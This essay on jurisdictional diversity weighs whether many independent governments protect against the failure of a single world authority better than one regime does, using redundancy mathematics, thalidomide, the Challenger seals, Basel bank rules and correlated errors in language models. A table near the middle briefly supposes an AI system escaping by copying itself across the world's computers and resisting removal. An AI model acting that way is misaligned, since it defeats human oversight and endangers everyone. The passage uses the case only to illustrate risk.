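# Jurisdictional Diversity as a Safeguard Against a Single Failure of Global Governance

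## What jurisdictional diversity is and which failures it is meant to survive

Jurisdictional diversity means having several jurisdictions that decide independently and have different rules. A jurisdiction is a territory or body of people whose government makes and enforces its own rules on the matter in question. It is usually a country, though a province or a city can be one on some matters. Since 1945, scientists and political theorists have proposed putting certain dangers under a global authority, first nuclear weapons and later climate change, biotechnology and artificial intelligence. The case for jurisdictional diversity is an objection to such proposals. Any single authority will sometimes fail, and when it does, people outside its control need to be able to notice and act differently. The law professor Craig Lerner's *The Tower of Babel Revisited* (2018) states this objection most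 fully for threats to human survival.

Suppose one world authority decides which methods of genetic engineering laboratories may use, and it bans a method that would have produced cheap vaccines and harmed nobody. Because no laboratory anywhere makes the vaccines, nobody can count the lives they would have saved, and the officials behind the ban see no evidence that would make them reconsider. The opposite mistake, licensing a dangerous method, does less damage if governments remain free to be stricter than the authority, because some of them probably will be. It becomes a worldwide mistake when the authority's approval also overrides national bans, or when an accident in one country can hurt people everywhere.

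In these cases, the authority's own staff might correct it if they saw the mistake and had enough standing to press the point, but nobody else would have the power to decide otherwise. Such an authority is a single point of governance failure, meaning that its error, capture or corruption harms everyone because nothing outside it can correct or replace it.

### Four properties that can come apart

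Jurisdictional diversity combines four properties: how many jurisdictions there are, how independently each one decides, how much their rules differ, and how capable each one is of acting alone. A world can have some of these properties without the others.

The number of jurisdictions is the easiest part of diversity to measure, but it gives little protection by itself. If 200 states copy one rulebook, they also copy its mistakes, which are then hardly more likely to be corrected than under a world authority. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *The World Forager Elite*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that much regulation already works this way. In his account, the United States had a reasonable system of property rights in radio spectrum until Herbert Hoover deliberately broke it, to create a problem that he could solve by nationalisation and so gain political power. Nearly every other country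 copied the worse system and kept it for decades. Hanson sees the same convergence in aviation rules, in the general refusal to allow human cloning (many had expected China to defy it), and in the sudden worldwide turn to lockdowns and masks early in the Covid pandemic. He attributes this convergence to blame, because a regulator who fails is blamed far more if they departed from what others do. As a result, policy varies a good deal over time but little between countries.

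These are examples rather than a measurement, and some of them can be explained in other ways. Aviation regulators may agree because investigators everywhere learn the same lessons from crashes, and Covid rules differed between countries more than Hanson allows. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it doesn't require a treaty. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* describes how opposition from scientists and activists held back even research on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, without any explicit ban.

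Independence is also distinct from difference. Governments that each study the evidence for themselves may settle on the same rule. Their agreement is then some reason to think the rule sound, and any of them can change course later. Rules can also differ without independence, as when a central authority sets different rules for different regions. Erwin Chemerinsky, a constitutional lawyer whom Lerner cites as a sceptic, points out that the US Congress could itself try different approaches in different places. Such trials would produce useful information, but they would last only as long as Congress wished, so they offer no safeguard to people worried about Congress itself.

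Capacity is the property people most easily forget. A government may be free to allow a technology but have no industry able to build it. Hanson suggests this is one reason so few countries broke ranks on nuclear power and aircraft, which both need advanced industry and large scale. Hanson also suggests that cautious regulators hesitate to defy standards set by the first countries to pursue a technology. The search for dangerous asteroids is a clearer case of limited capacity. Lerner credits most of the progress to NASA, the American space agency, with contributions from a few others, so only a handful of the world's roughly 195 states count for that work.

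### Error, capture and tyranny

A global regime is any arrangement that binds the whole world on a matter. It can fail through honest error, capture or tyranny, and each kind of failure lasts for a different reason.

An honest error is one made by officials who mean well but have the facts wrong. A mistaken ban lasts because it prevents the comparison that would expose the mistake. If a ban keeps laboratories from making certain vaccines, for example, nobody can see what those vaccines would have done. A mistaken permission is easier to notice because its harms are visible, and it becomes permanent only if no later decision can undo those harms. Habits inside institutions make both kinds of error worse. Lerner observes that analysts tend to do well by telling superiors what they want to hear, and that dissenters who turn out to be right years later are often no longer in a position to benefit.

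Capture is control of a public authority by a faction, firm or person who uses it for private ends. Better information does not cure it, because the people in control know what they are doing. It lasts because they profit from it and control the appointments and budgets that anyone else would need to end it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes two thinkers who share this worry. Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations who favoured a system of sovereign states, expected a world government to pursue its own organisational interests at the expense of those states. B. S. Chimni, a postcolonial critic, thinks international economic institutions are already forming an early global state that serves powerful countries and the owners of transnational capital. If Hanson is right about Hoover and the radio spectrum, a self-interested decision in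 one country can also spread by imitation, even when there is no global body to capture.

Tyranny is rule by force that its subjects cannot end. A national tyranny has foreign enemies, exiles beyond its reach, and neighbours whose lives its subjects can compare with their own. A world tyranny would have none of these. The economist Bryan Caplan remarked on Econlib (2005) that the main totalitarian regimes of the past did not last very long. Each, however, had an outside world to contend with.

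A failure that has become permanent is called lock-in, meaning that the people living under it can no longer change it. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill lists mechanisms that might produce lock-in within the lifetimes of people alive today. Two bear directly on world government: a global concentration of power, and institutions enforced by artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities). MacAskill is not very confident that any of this will happen, but he thinks it is likely enough to be worth preparing for.

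### From a treaty to a world state

The danger depends on the kind of regime, and some arrangements do not amount to a regime. Lerner describes "soft law", meaning voluntary codes and informal cooperation, such as the guidelines that biologists drafted at Asilomar, California, in 1975 for experiments that combine DNA from different sources. Anne-Marie Slaughter, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, would extend this to networks of national regulators and judges who share information and harmonise their rules without coercion. Soft law and these networks are not binding, but they can still make rules uniform, and soft law sometimes becomes binding law.

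A treaty goes further. Governments accept a limit on one subject, perhaps with inspectors, and keep control of everything else. Lerner's examples include the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the World Trade Organization. A government that comes to think a treaty mistaken can usually leave it, though leaving has consequences, and it still has its own laboratories, courts and army. Thomas Pogge's proposal, also in the Encyclopedia, would divide final authority by subject. A world body with its own means of enforcement would decide some matters and states would decide others. A government that disagreed with the world body could not opt out of its decisions, but it would still govern freely on other matters.

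World government proper is at the far end. Richard Falk's definition has four parts: compulsory settlement of all disputes by a third party under law, complete disarmament of states and regions, a global legislature with the power to enforce its laws, and some form of central leadership. Disarmament is probably the largest step for anyone worried about correcting mistakes, because under a central enforcer it removes the ability to act alone on any subject the centre cares about, whereas a treaty removes differences on only one subject. But not every definition of a world state requires disarmament. Alexander Wendt, who thinks such a state is inevitable, requires only a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. He would leave culture, the economy and local politics to the nations, which could even keep their armies.

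### The case for a common power

The argument for uniform rules, which Lerner sets out before attacking it, starts from harms that cross borders. If 194 governments see the danger in carbon emissions or reckless work on artificial intelligence and hold back, but one large country does not, the 194 bear the losses from their restraint and remain exposed. This is defection, a jurisdiction's refusal or failure to keep a limit that others keep, to their detriment. When an accident in one place can reach everyone, the laxest jurisdiction sets the risk for all, and the chance that at least one will be lax grows with the number of jurisdictions. The problem is unlikely to correct itself, because the country that takes the risk keeps the gains while much of the harm falls on foreigners who have no vote there. The argument is strong for harms of this kind, but it does not support uniform rules where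 the effects stay within one jurisdiction.

Its philosophical ancestor is Thomas Hobbes, who argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people are near enough to equal that the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others. Each therefore has reason to fear the rest and to strike first. Promises that nobody enforces "are but words", so the only escape is for everyone to hand their power to one man or one assembly. Hobbes did not extend this argument to kings, even though they face each other in the "posture of gladiators" with no power above them. Sovereigns at odds with one another still protect the industry of their subjects, he reasoned, so their rivalry does not produce the misery of lawless individuals. The Encyclopedia identifies this as the first statement of the view that a world state is unnecessary, and adds that Hobbes thought leagues between states both lawful and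 useful.

That exemption for states depends on what weapons can do. A king with forts on the frontier could keep his farmers fairly safe, but no government can protect its people that well against a nuclear attack. Daniel Deudney argued in the 1990s that destructive technology has made states as vulnerable as individuals in Hobbes's state of nature, and Wendt built on this in predicting a world state. But Deudney now regards a top-down world state as impractical and prefers a federal order in which states restrain one another.

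Immanuel Kant took the other side in the *First Supplement* to *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He conceded that a world of separate states is a condition of war unless a federation prevents the fighting, but he still thought it better than merging them under one superior power. Laws lose force as a government's territory grows, he wrote, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" that stifles the seeds of good and then collapses into anarchy. He contrasted the peace of despotism, which comes from weakening every power, with a peace that rests on an equilibrium between lively competitors. Two centuries later, John Rawls likewise expected a world government to be either a global despotism or a fragile empire full of civil strife. The idea that a bad world government might last for ever is more modern, and it depends on technology that Kant did not take into account.

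The current debate includes many positions between full state sovereignty and a world state. Debra Satz considers the choice between sovereign states and an all-powerful centre too crude, because many federal and regional arrangements are possible. Michael Walzer wants many agents to pursue human values by many routes, and considers the hope of a single good agent a delusion. Torbjörn Tännsjö objects to mixed schemes, arguing that somebody has to decide which questions belong to the centre, and that unless the centre can enforce its answer, states are back in the state of nature. His objection is a real difficulty for anyone who wants a few global rules and freedom on all other matters.

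### Lerner's counter-case and the four protections

Lerner's title refers to the biblical story of the Tower of Babel, in which God confuses the builders' languages and scatters them. He disputes the idea that global threats require global governance, which he thinks rests more on the repetition of the word "global" than on reasoning. He makes six objections. Nations have different stakes in each danger and will not agree (residents of Yakutsk, where January averages -38°C, have little reason to pay taxes to fight warming). A single institution is prone to groupthink. Central rules reduce experimentation and also remove redundancy. Global bodies answer to no clear electorate. Finally, rivalry between nations produces achievements, such as the moon landing, that cooperation might not.

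Not all of this supports diversity. If a global regime is infeasible, there is less need to fear one. The point about accountability concerns how well a government works, and Lerner's main example, the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bomb, was a secret programme under one chain of command. His cases of groupthink include the failures of American intelligence before the attacks of September 2001 and Israel's failure to foresee the war of 1973. These happened inside national governments, so they count against a world authority only if other governments would have avoided the same mistake. Lerner also grants that a decisive cure in a terrible epidemic would most likely come from central planning, and he warns against overstating the danger of global tyranny, though he insists that it should be weighed.

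People claim four protections for diversity, which are drawn here from Lerner's article and related writing. Redundancy means that when one unit fails, another can do its job, and its value depends on the units being truly independent. Experimentation means that jurisdictions try different rules and everyone can compare the results, as Americans hope to do when they call their states laboratories. A refuge is a jurisdiction that people, ideas or institutions suppressed elsewhere can reach and survive in. Lerner gives refuge no heading of its own, but Ilya Somin relies on it in the Cato Institute's *cosmopolitan case against world government* when he objects that nobody could leave a world government by "voting with their feet". Outside checks on tyranny are the limits that independent states place on a bad government by competing with it, exposing it or fighting it, as the Greek cities fought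 Persia in the story from Herodotus that ends Lerner's argument.

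## Redundancy: when a second government is a backup

The case for redundancy in government comes from engineering, particularly from early computers. These contained thousands of vacuum tubes that occasionally gave wrong signals, and over a long calculation even rare errors added up. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), the mathematician John von Neumann showed how a machine could be more reliable than its parts.

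His basic idea was to feed the same data to three identical machines and accept whatever answer at least two of them gave. If each machine errs with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only when two or three err, which has probability 3p² − 2p³. For machines that err 1% of the time, that is about 1 in 3,400.

The device that counts the votes can fail too. Von Neumann found that voting can keep errors under control only if each component, including the vote counter, errs less than about one time in six. At higher rates, repeated voting makes the output no better than chance. Even with components reliable enough for voting to work, the final error stays slightly above the vote counter's own rate. For example, components that err 8% of the time leave a final error of about 10%. Reducing the error further takes far more copies. Von Neumann replaced each wire with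 a bundle of wires carrying the same signal and assumed components that err 0.5% of the time. The chance of a malfunction then fell from about 3% with 1,000 wires to a few in ten billion with 10,000. He also had to shuffle the wires between stages, because copies that share an error can reinforce it instead of outvoting it.

Governments do not fit this design exactly. If countries decided by majority vote which drugs to allow, the body that counted the votes and enforced the result would be a single point of failure. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, describes the same difficulty in aircraft. The systems that detect a fault and switch to a backup cannot all have backups, because those backups would need another system to switch between them. Separate countries avoid the problem because each acts on its own judgement instead of voting, and the protection comes from at least one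 of them getting it right.

### Is duplication in government waste?

Administrators traditionally saw duplication as wasteful, so if two agencies ran services over the same route, the tidy solution was to merge them. The political scientist Martin Landau attacked this view in a 1969 article, "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap". He took von Neumann's result to mean that an organisation, too, can be more reliable than any of its parts. He added, in a passage reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?*, that this protection is cheap, because each extra unit multiplies reliability while adding only its own cost. The blog gives the example of a process without redundancy, in which all 100 steps have to work. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the whole process succeeds only 37% of the time.

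Landau also argued that an organisation cut down to the minimum number of parts could not detect its own errors. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* quotes him on this point and applies it to American weapons programmes, where officials with a single design have nothing to compare it with. In the blog's example, the US Department of Defense was paying over $400 million for an average rocket launch, and it learned how high that price was only when SpaceX built a rocket that could do the job for under $100 million.

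Landau was writing about agencies inside one government, however, so his argument reaches separate countries only by analogy.

Jonathan Bendor, another political scientist, tested Landau's idea on city transport in *Redundancy in Public Transit* (1980), the forerunner of his book *Parallel Systems* (1985). In the San Francisco Bay Area, one agency ran buses and another ran trains in some of the same areas. Two long strikes stopped the buses, while mechanical faults and labour disputes disrupted the trains. Because the agencies were almost completely independent, problems in one did not impair the other, and the combined system was more reliable than either part. Access Magazine's *Redundancy the Lesson from the Loma Prieta Earthquake* describes a harsher test in 1989, when the earthquake closed the Bay Bridge. Drivers could take other bridges, and many commuters switched to the railway tunnel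 under the bay, which had ample spare capacity.

Bendor's comparison city, Washington, D.C., had a single authority for buses and trains, and the system ran more reliably than he had expected, which he credits to conservative engineering. Cutting bus routes that ran alongside the railway saved several million dollars a year, but Bendor found no clear evidence that the merger itself had saved money. Managers were also preoccupied with finishing the railway and neglected the ageing buses for years. A carefully designed monopoly can therefore work well, but its customers have no alternative when its managers neglect them. Three cities are too few to establish a general rule.

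### Three kinds of task

Lerner supports his case for many governments with two calculations. In the first, three independent systems each have a 1% chance of failing, and any one of them is enough. The chance that all three fail is 0.01³, or one in a million. In the second, ten independent teams each have a 10% chance of solving a problem. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, about 35%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. In general, if each of n independent teams succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

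Lerner credits the first calculation to von Neumann, but it sets a looser requirement than von Neumann's own scheme, in which two machines out of three must be right. Both of Lerner's calculations also assume that units fail independently, but a shared cause can make them all fail together. In the second, Lerner says that ten separate teams would do considerably better than all fifty people working together, but he infers this from the dangers of groupthink and does not estimate how the fifty would do. The fifty would probably do better on some problems, such as a large vaccine trial, which a team of five cannot run.

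The calculations also apply only when one success is enough. Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, distinguish military cases where a commander needs only the best result from those where every unit's output counts. American bombers, submarines and land-based missiles are an example of the first kind, because any one of them was meant to be able to inflict massive damage on the Soviet Union. With dangerous technology, the worst result may decide the outcome. Economists, following Jack Hirshleifer's work in the 1980s, call cases decided by the best result "best-shot" problems and cases decided by the worst "weakest-link" problems.

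Adding engines to an aeroplane reduces one risk and increases another. If the plane can fly on one engine, extra engines make a total loss of power less likely. But a fire in any engine can destroy the plane, and Ghaffarzadegan points out in *How a System Backfires* that every added engine is one more that might catch fire. Similarly, if ten countries each have a 10% chance of causing a worldwide disaster, the chance that at least one does so is 65%, the same as the chance that at least one of ten teams finds a cure when each has a 10% chance of success.

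There are also tasks where the damage from a mistake stays local. If a country adopts a bad pension law, it harms its own citizens but not other countries. Having more jurisdictions limits how many people each mistake harms, though it does not make any one mistake less likely.

| Task | What decides the outcome | Effect of more independent governments |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a vaccine during a pandemic | One success is enough | Helps |
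| Finding a reliable way to keep advanced AI under human control | One success is enough, if every developer then uses it | Helps |
| Preventing the release of an engineered virus that spreads worldwide | One failure ruins all | Hurts |
| Preventing the escape of an AI system that can copy itself across the world's computers and resist removal | One failure ruins all | Hurts |
| Deciding whether to license a drug with hidden side effects | Damage stays local | Limits losses |
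| Deciding whether to let software select benefit claimants for fraud investigation | Damage stays local | Limits losses |

The Netherlands provides a real example of the last row. Its tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a computerised risk score, and the scandal helped bring down the Dutch government in 2021. The accusations were disastrous for those families, but they did not take benefits away from anyone in Belgium.

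The condition in the second row matters because a cure works for whoever takes it, even if other countries refuse it, but a method of controlling AI may not work that way. If a single developer who ignores the method can endanger everyone, then one success is enough to find it, but every developer must use it. Keeping one free society alive is also less simple than finding a cure. One surviving society is enough to preserve the example and the knowledge, but it does little immediate good for people elsewhere, and a conqueror who has taken nine countries is better placed to take the tenth.

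In some work, a single success can benefit everyone and a single failure can harm everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that each laboratory studying a dangerous virus has a 10% chance of finding a cure and a 1% chance of accidentally starting a pandemic. Going from one laboratory to ten raises the chance of a cure from 10% to 65%, and the chance of a pandemic from 1% to nearly 10%. The nine extra laboratories are worth having only if a pandemic would be less than about six times as bad as a cure would be good. Another ten would add 23 points to the chance of a cure and almost 9 to the chance of a pandemic, so the pandemic would have to be less than about three times as bad. In general, the benefit of another attempt shrinks as success becomes likely anyway, while the added danger stays nearly constant as long as the total risk is small.

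More decision-makers can make a one-failure task safer if none of them can act alone. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) describes the "two-man rule" for handling nuclear weapons, under which nobody works on a weapon without a second person present, and reports that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule. If two governments each had an independent 1% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous experiment, and both had to consent, the chance of a wrong approval would be 1 in 10,000. But requiring both to consent would remove some of the freedom to act alone that makes jurisdictions useful as backups, and it would let either government block an experiment worth doing.

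### Thalidomide

Thalidomide is the best-known case of one government avoiding another's mistake. Chemie Grünenthal began selling the sedative in West Germany in 1957. Doctors recommended it for morning sickness, and it went on sale in dozens of countries. In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier.

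Under the law at the time, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey thought the evidence of safety was poor and repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. In February 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from Leslie Florence, a Scottish doctor whose patients had developed numbness and tingling in their hands and feet after long use of thalidomide. She asked the company about nerve damage. She had earlier studied how drugs affect pregnant animals, and she also asked for evidence that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy, which the company could not supply.

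In November 1961 the Hamburg paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or shortened limbs, and Grünenthal withdrew the drug in West Germany that month. William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, reported the same suspicion in *The Lancet* in December. Richardson-Merrell withdrew its application to sell the drug in the United States in March 1962.

Thalidomide injured more than 10,000 children worldwide, roughly 5,000 of them in West Germany, and many died soon after birth. The official American count is 17, though survivors have argued that it is too low. Those cases occurred partly because Richardson-Merrell had given doctors more than two million tablets for supposed trials, which the law allowed without approval. If Americans had used the drug as widely as West Germans did, the United States, with more than three times the population, would probably have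 had well over 10,000 victims.

American independence therefore prevented a great deal of harm, partly through information from abroad. The first warning came from British patients, and the proof came from babies in Germany and Australia. But unlike a spare engine, which keeps the passengers safe when it takes over, Kelsey's refusal did not protect children in countries that had already approved the drug. The evidence also did not always spread quickly. Canada had approved the drug and left it on sale until March 1962, about three months after sales ended in West Germany.

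A world drug agency with Kelsey on its staff might have spared everyone, as a supporter of world government could point out, but nobody in 1957 knew which reviewer to choose. The FDA was not reliably wiser than other regulators either, since a less stubborn reviewer could have let the 60 days run out. East Germany also refused the drug, under a very different political system. Because several regulators decided separately, nobody had to know in advance which of them would be right.

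### Drugs that arrive late

A regulator can also kill people by refusing or delaying a good drug. After thalidomide, Congress passed a law in 1962 that required companies to prove a drug effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year had fallen by more than half, and he blamed the law for most of the drop. Other researchers thought companies were also running out of easy discoveries. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, avoided part of this dispute by comparing the United States with Britain over the same years. He found that British patients had received many useful medicines first, and he called the American delay the "drug lag". It could be measured only by comparison with a country where the drugs had arrived sooner.

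A foreign approval can sometimes provide a backup as well as expose a delay. In 2013 Princeton University had an outbreak of meningitis B, and the United States had no licensed vaccine against that strain. European regulators had approved one, Bexsero, that January. The FDA allowed Princeton to import it, and thousands of students received it more than a year before the agency licensed it for general use. The backup worked because the vaccine already existed, somebody could ship it, and the FDA was willing to make an exception, which it could have refused.

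The faster regulator is not always right. Britain allowed the heart drug practolol in 1970, but doctors had largely stopped using it by the middle of the decade because it damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal linings. The FDA never approved it. A patient would have done best with British decisions on some drugs and American decisions on others, but it was clear only afterwards which country had made the better decision on each drug.

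### Do backups make people careless?

The political scientist Scott Sagan argues in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding backups can make a system less safe. He was responding to calls for more guards at American nuclear sites after the September 2001 attacks. He warns of a shared failure, such as a traitor among the guards. He also argues that people shirk when they expect somebody else to do the job, and take more risks when they think a backup will protect them.

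In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the design writer Don Norman suggests NASA's Genesis spacecraft as a possible case of shirking. The spacecraft crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, although more than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman suspects that each reviewer was less careful because so many others were checking. His examples of risk-taking include drivers who go faster once they have seat belts. These explanations are plausible, but the Genesis case does not show that fewer reviewers would have found the fault.

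How much shirking matters depends on how fast effort falls as guards are added. In one of Sagan's models, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everybody's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards do best, with an 84% chance that at least one succeeds, and six guards are useless. Bunn replaced the subtraction with a 15% proportional cut for each new guard. Five guards then do best, at about 92%, and adding more never reduces effectiveness to zero. If the cut is only 5%, effectiveness soon approaches 100%. Bunn notes that no public data show which version is right. Ghaffarzadegan later built a computer simulation of Sagan's ideas, in which shirking made extra guards inefficient and worsened the damage from traitors, while risk-taking alone did not make the system backfire. That model also rests on assumed relationships, so it cannot establish how real guards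 behave.

Bendor's work, though earlier, offers some evidence on the other side. In Minneapolis-St. Paul, two regional agencies drew up competing transport plans, and neither eased off in the hope that the other would do the work. They argued, the legislature had time to consider the choices, and the final design was one neither agency had foreseen. The rivalry also became unpleasantly personal, and Bendor recommended formal rules to contain it.

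The difference probably comes from who gets the credit and the blame. Guards on the same site share one duty, and it may be hard to tell who neglected it, whereas rival agencies want to win. A national drug regulator answers to its own country's patients, so it has a reason to check a drug properly even when foreign regulators have also checked it. However, small countries often save money by relying on a larger country's decision.

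Shirking is more likely where everyone benefits no matter who does the work, as with vaccine research or the search for dangerous asteroids. One success is enough in these tasks, so Lerner's arithmetic may overstate the benefit of redundancy in the same cases where that benefit looks greatest. If ten governments each expect the others to find a vaccine, and cut their spending until each has a 3% chance instead of 10%, the chance that anyone finds it falls from 65% to 26%. A single programme with a 30% chance would then be more likely to succeed.

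## Independence: how separate governments come to fail together

Backups can fail together even when everyone does their job. A common-cause failure occurs when one cause disables several supposedly separate units, such as when a flood stops both the main and spare pumps at a power station.

Engineers often allow for it with a simple model. Suppose each of n units fails with probability p, and a share β of those failures comes from causes that strike every unit at once. Then, approximately:

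P(all n fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

Here βp is the chance of a shared failure, and ((1 − β)p)ⁿ is the chance that all n units fail for separate reasons. Adding units quickly shrinks the second chance but does not change βp.

If five jurisdictions each have a 10% chance of getting a decision wrong, and their mistakes are independent, all five get it wrong once in 100,000 times. If a tenth of their mistakes are shared (β = 0.1), all five get it wrong about 1% of the time, a thousand times as often. The table gives the chance that every jurisdiction fails for different values of β.

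| Jurisdictions | β = 0 | β = 1% | β = 10% | β = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.08% | 1.81% | 5.25% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.20% | 1.07% | 5.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.10% | 1.00% | 5.00% |

With β at 10%, nearly all the reduction in risk comes from the first two or three jurisdictions. Adding every other state in the world would lower the risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point, far less than cutting β from 10% to 1% would.

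Apostolakis (1975), in *The Effect of a Certain Class of Potential Common Mode Failures*, applied similar reasoning to the channels that protect a nuclear reactor. In his example, each channel fails by chance about once in ten years, a shared cause disables all of them about once in a hundred years, and staff test them about every five weeks. Between tests, the chance of a shared failure is 1 in 1,000. The chance that two channels fail separately is 1 in 10,000, and for four channels it is 1 in 100 million. So with even one backup, the shared cause is the main danger. Apostolakis added that engineers have to estimate the rate of shared failures largely by judgement, because a new system can fail in new ways. Governments keep no comparable failure records, so a β of 10% is only an illustration.

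### Two seals of the same kind

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the disaster to failed seals in one joint of a booster rocket. Each joint had two rubber O-rings, and the second was a backup for the first.

The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, originally planned two different kinds of seal. According to the Commission, Thiokol expected them to be a better safeguard than two alike, because they depended on different manufacturing tolerances and responded differently during assembly. It switched to a matching pair, with NASA's agreement, because that made the rocket easier to put together. In 1977 a test with pressurised water showed that the joint opened under pressure instead of closing. This movement loosened the first seal and could also lift the second away from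 its surface. NASA nevertheless listed the joint as having a working backup until December 1982, and was still flying the design when Challenger took off on a morning cold enough to stiffen both seals.

Downer suggests that the second ring may have made things worse by making managers overconfident, since no earlier failure had got past both rings. He also doubts that using different designs fully solves the problem. In experiments, systems with different designs were safer than systems with identical ones, but less safe than they would have been with full independence. Engineers with similar professional backgrounds tend to produce similar designs when they are given the same description of a problem. They also tend to agree on which conditions are normal. If several teams design engines to survive birds of up to four pounds, a 20-pound swan will threaten all of the engines, however different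 they are inside.

Finance ministries whose economists attended the same graduate schools may disagree about many things and still all fail to plan for the same event.

### Copying, shared experts and dominant markets

Copying is the most obvious way for governments to lose their independence, as in Hanson's account of radio spectrum. *Mind the gap* (Beck, Jones and Knaack, 2019) describes this in banking. A small group of regulators, mainly from rich countries, writes the international standards. Many poorer countries then adopt them unchanged despite substantial costs and risks, partly because their regulators worry about reputation and competition. A government that copies a foreign rule to protect its reputation will probably miss a mistake that it might have caught by examining the rule first.

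Governments can also decide separately but rely on the same advice. In March 2020 the World Health Organization told the public that Covid was not airborne, and early guidance in many countries focused on handwashing and distance, with little about ventilation. Japan's advisers had studied clusters of cases themselves and were already telling people to avoid closed spaces, crowded places and close contact. The WHO was promoting the same advice by July.

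Aviation has a rule against this kind of dependence. Downer describes an airliner that had multiple engine failures because the same mechanics had serviced all three engines and left out their sealing rings. Airlines that fly twin-engined planes across wide oceans must have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine, but few governments have an equivalent rule for their advisers.

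A dominant market can spread its rules to countries whose governments never adopt them. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls one form of this the "Brussels effect". Companies that sell in the European Union often follow its rules everywhere, because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. Governments feel the pressure as well. In 2002, during a food shortage, Zambia refused American aid that contained genetically modified maize. Its government cited health, but it also feared that the maize would spread to local farms and that they would lose customers in Europe. The refusal was therefore weak evidence that Zambia had independently examined the crop and found it dangerous.

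### Bank capital before 2008

Governments that harmonise standards intend to have the same rule. The best-studied example is bank capital, the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. The first Basel accord (1988) aimed at "international convergence" of capital rules, as quoted in Global Network for Advanced Management's *Is Making Banks Follow the Same Rules a Bad Idea?* (2015).

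Under the accord, banks needed capital worth at least 8% of their assets, but assets that the rules treated as safe counted for less. A business loan counted in full, and a home mortgage counted at half its value. Under American rules from 2002, and later under the second Basel accord, a security backed by a pool of mortgages could count at a fifth of its value if it had a top credit rating. A bank therefore needed $4 of capital to hold $100 of mortgages, but only $1.60 to hold $100 of top-rated securities made from mortgages.

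The law professor Roberta Romano argues in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation* (2019) that these incentives led banks around the world to buy the same assets. Banks also used the securities as collateral for short-term loans, which they expected to keep renewing. Just before the crisis, commercial banks sponsored $714 billion of one kind of this borrowing in dollars, of which banks from outside the United States accounted for $412 billion. When American borrowers with poor credit began to default, lenders could not tell which banks held the bad mortgages, so they stopped renewing loans even to banks that might have been sound. Banks then had to sell assets quickly, which pushed prices down further, and a mistake about American housing led to a banking crisis in Europe too.

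Romano adds that harmonised rules are slow to correct. Financial products change quickly, but many countries must take part in revising the accord.

Defenders of common rules reply that banks are international. Riles, in *Is New Governance the Ideal Architecture for Global Financial Regulation?*, treats the oversight of global banks under many regimes as a central challenge for regulators. A bank's failure can hurt people in countries that had no say in how it was run. A country that requires less capital may also give its banks a competitive advantage, which puts pressure on other countries to relax their own rules. American and British regulators made this complaint about Japanese banks in the 1980s. The accord also set only minimums, so any government could demand more.

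The accord may also get too much of the blame. *Appreciating diversity* summarises an argument by the economists Charles Goodhart and Wolf Wagner that banks tend to become alike even without regulation. Governments are more likely to rescue banks that fail together, and no single bank bears the full cost of making the whole system more uniform. Banks also copy one another. Goodhart and Wagner (2012), in *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, still criticise the third Basel accord for ignoring the problem. Canada also applied the Basel rules, yet none of its large banks failed, which is hard to explain if Basel alone caused the crisis.

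Romano's argument seems strongest as an explanation of how the crisis spread. She accepts that diversity has costs and does not object to regulators cooperating across borders. In *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions*, she proposes allowing national experiments within the Basel framework.

Governments can also share a minimum without sharing every judgement behind it. Since the crisis, the accord has included a second requirement, that banks hold capital equal to at least 3% of their total exposures, however safe those look. A bank cannot reduce this requirement by exchanging mortgages for top-rated securities. But the rule can tempt banks to make riskier loans, because a risky loan needs no more capital under it than a safe one. Banks around the world could still all respond in the same way.

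### Asking the same AI models

Public officials have begun to consult AI. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 3,152 employees of Colombia's judicial branch, about a third of whom had used AI. If many governments take advice from a few large language models (systems such as ChatGPT that learn from vast amounts of text), a flaw in one model could mislead all its users at once. Using models from different companies helps only to the extent that those models make different mistakes.

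In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. In one dataset of 71 models, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. In another dataset of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when different companies had made them.

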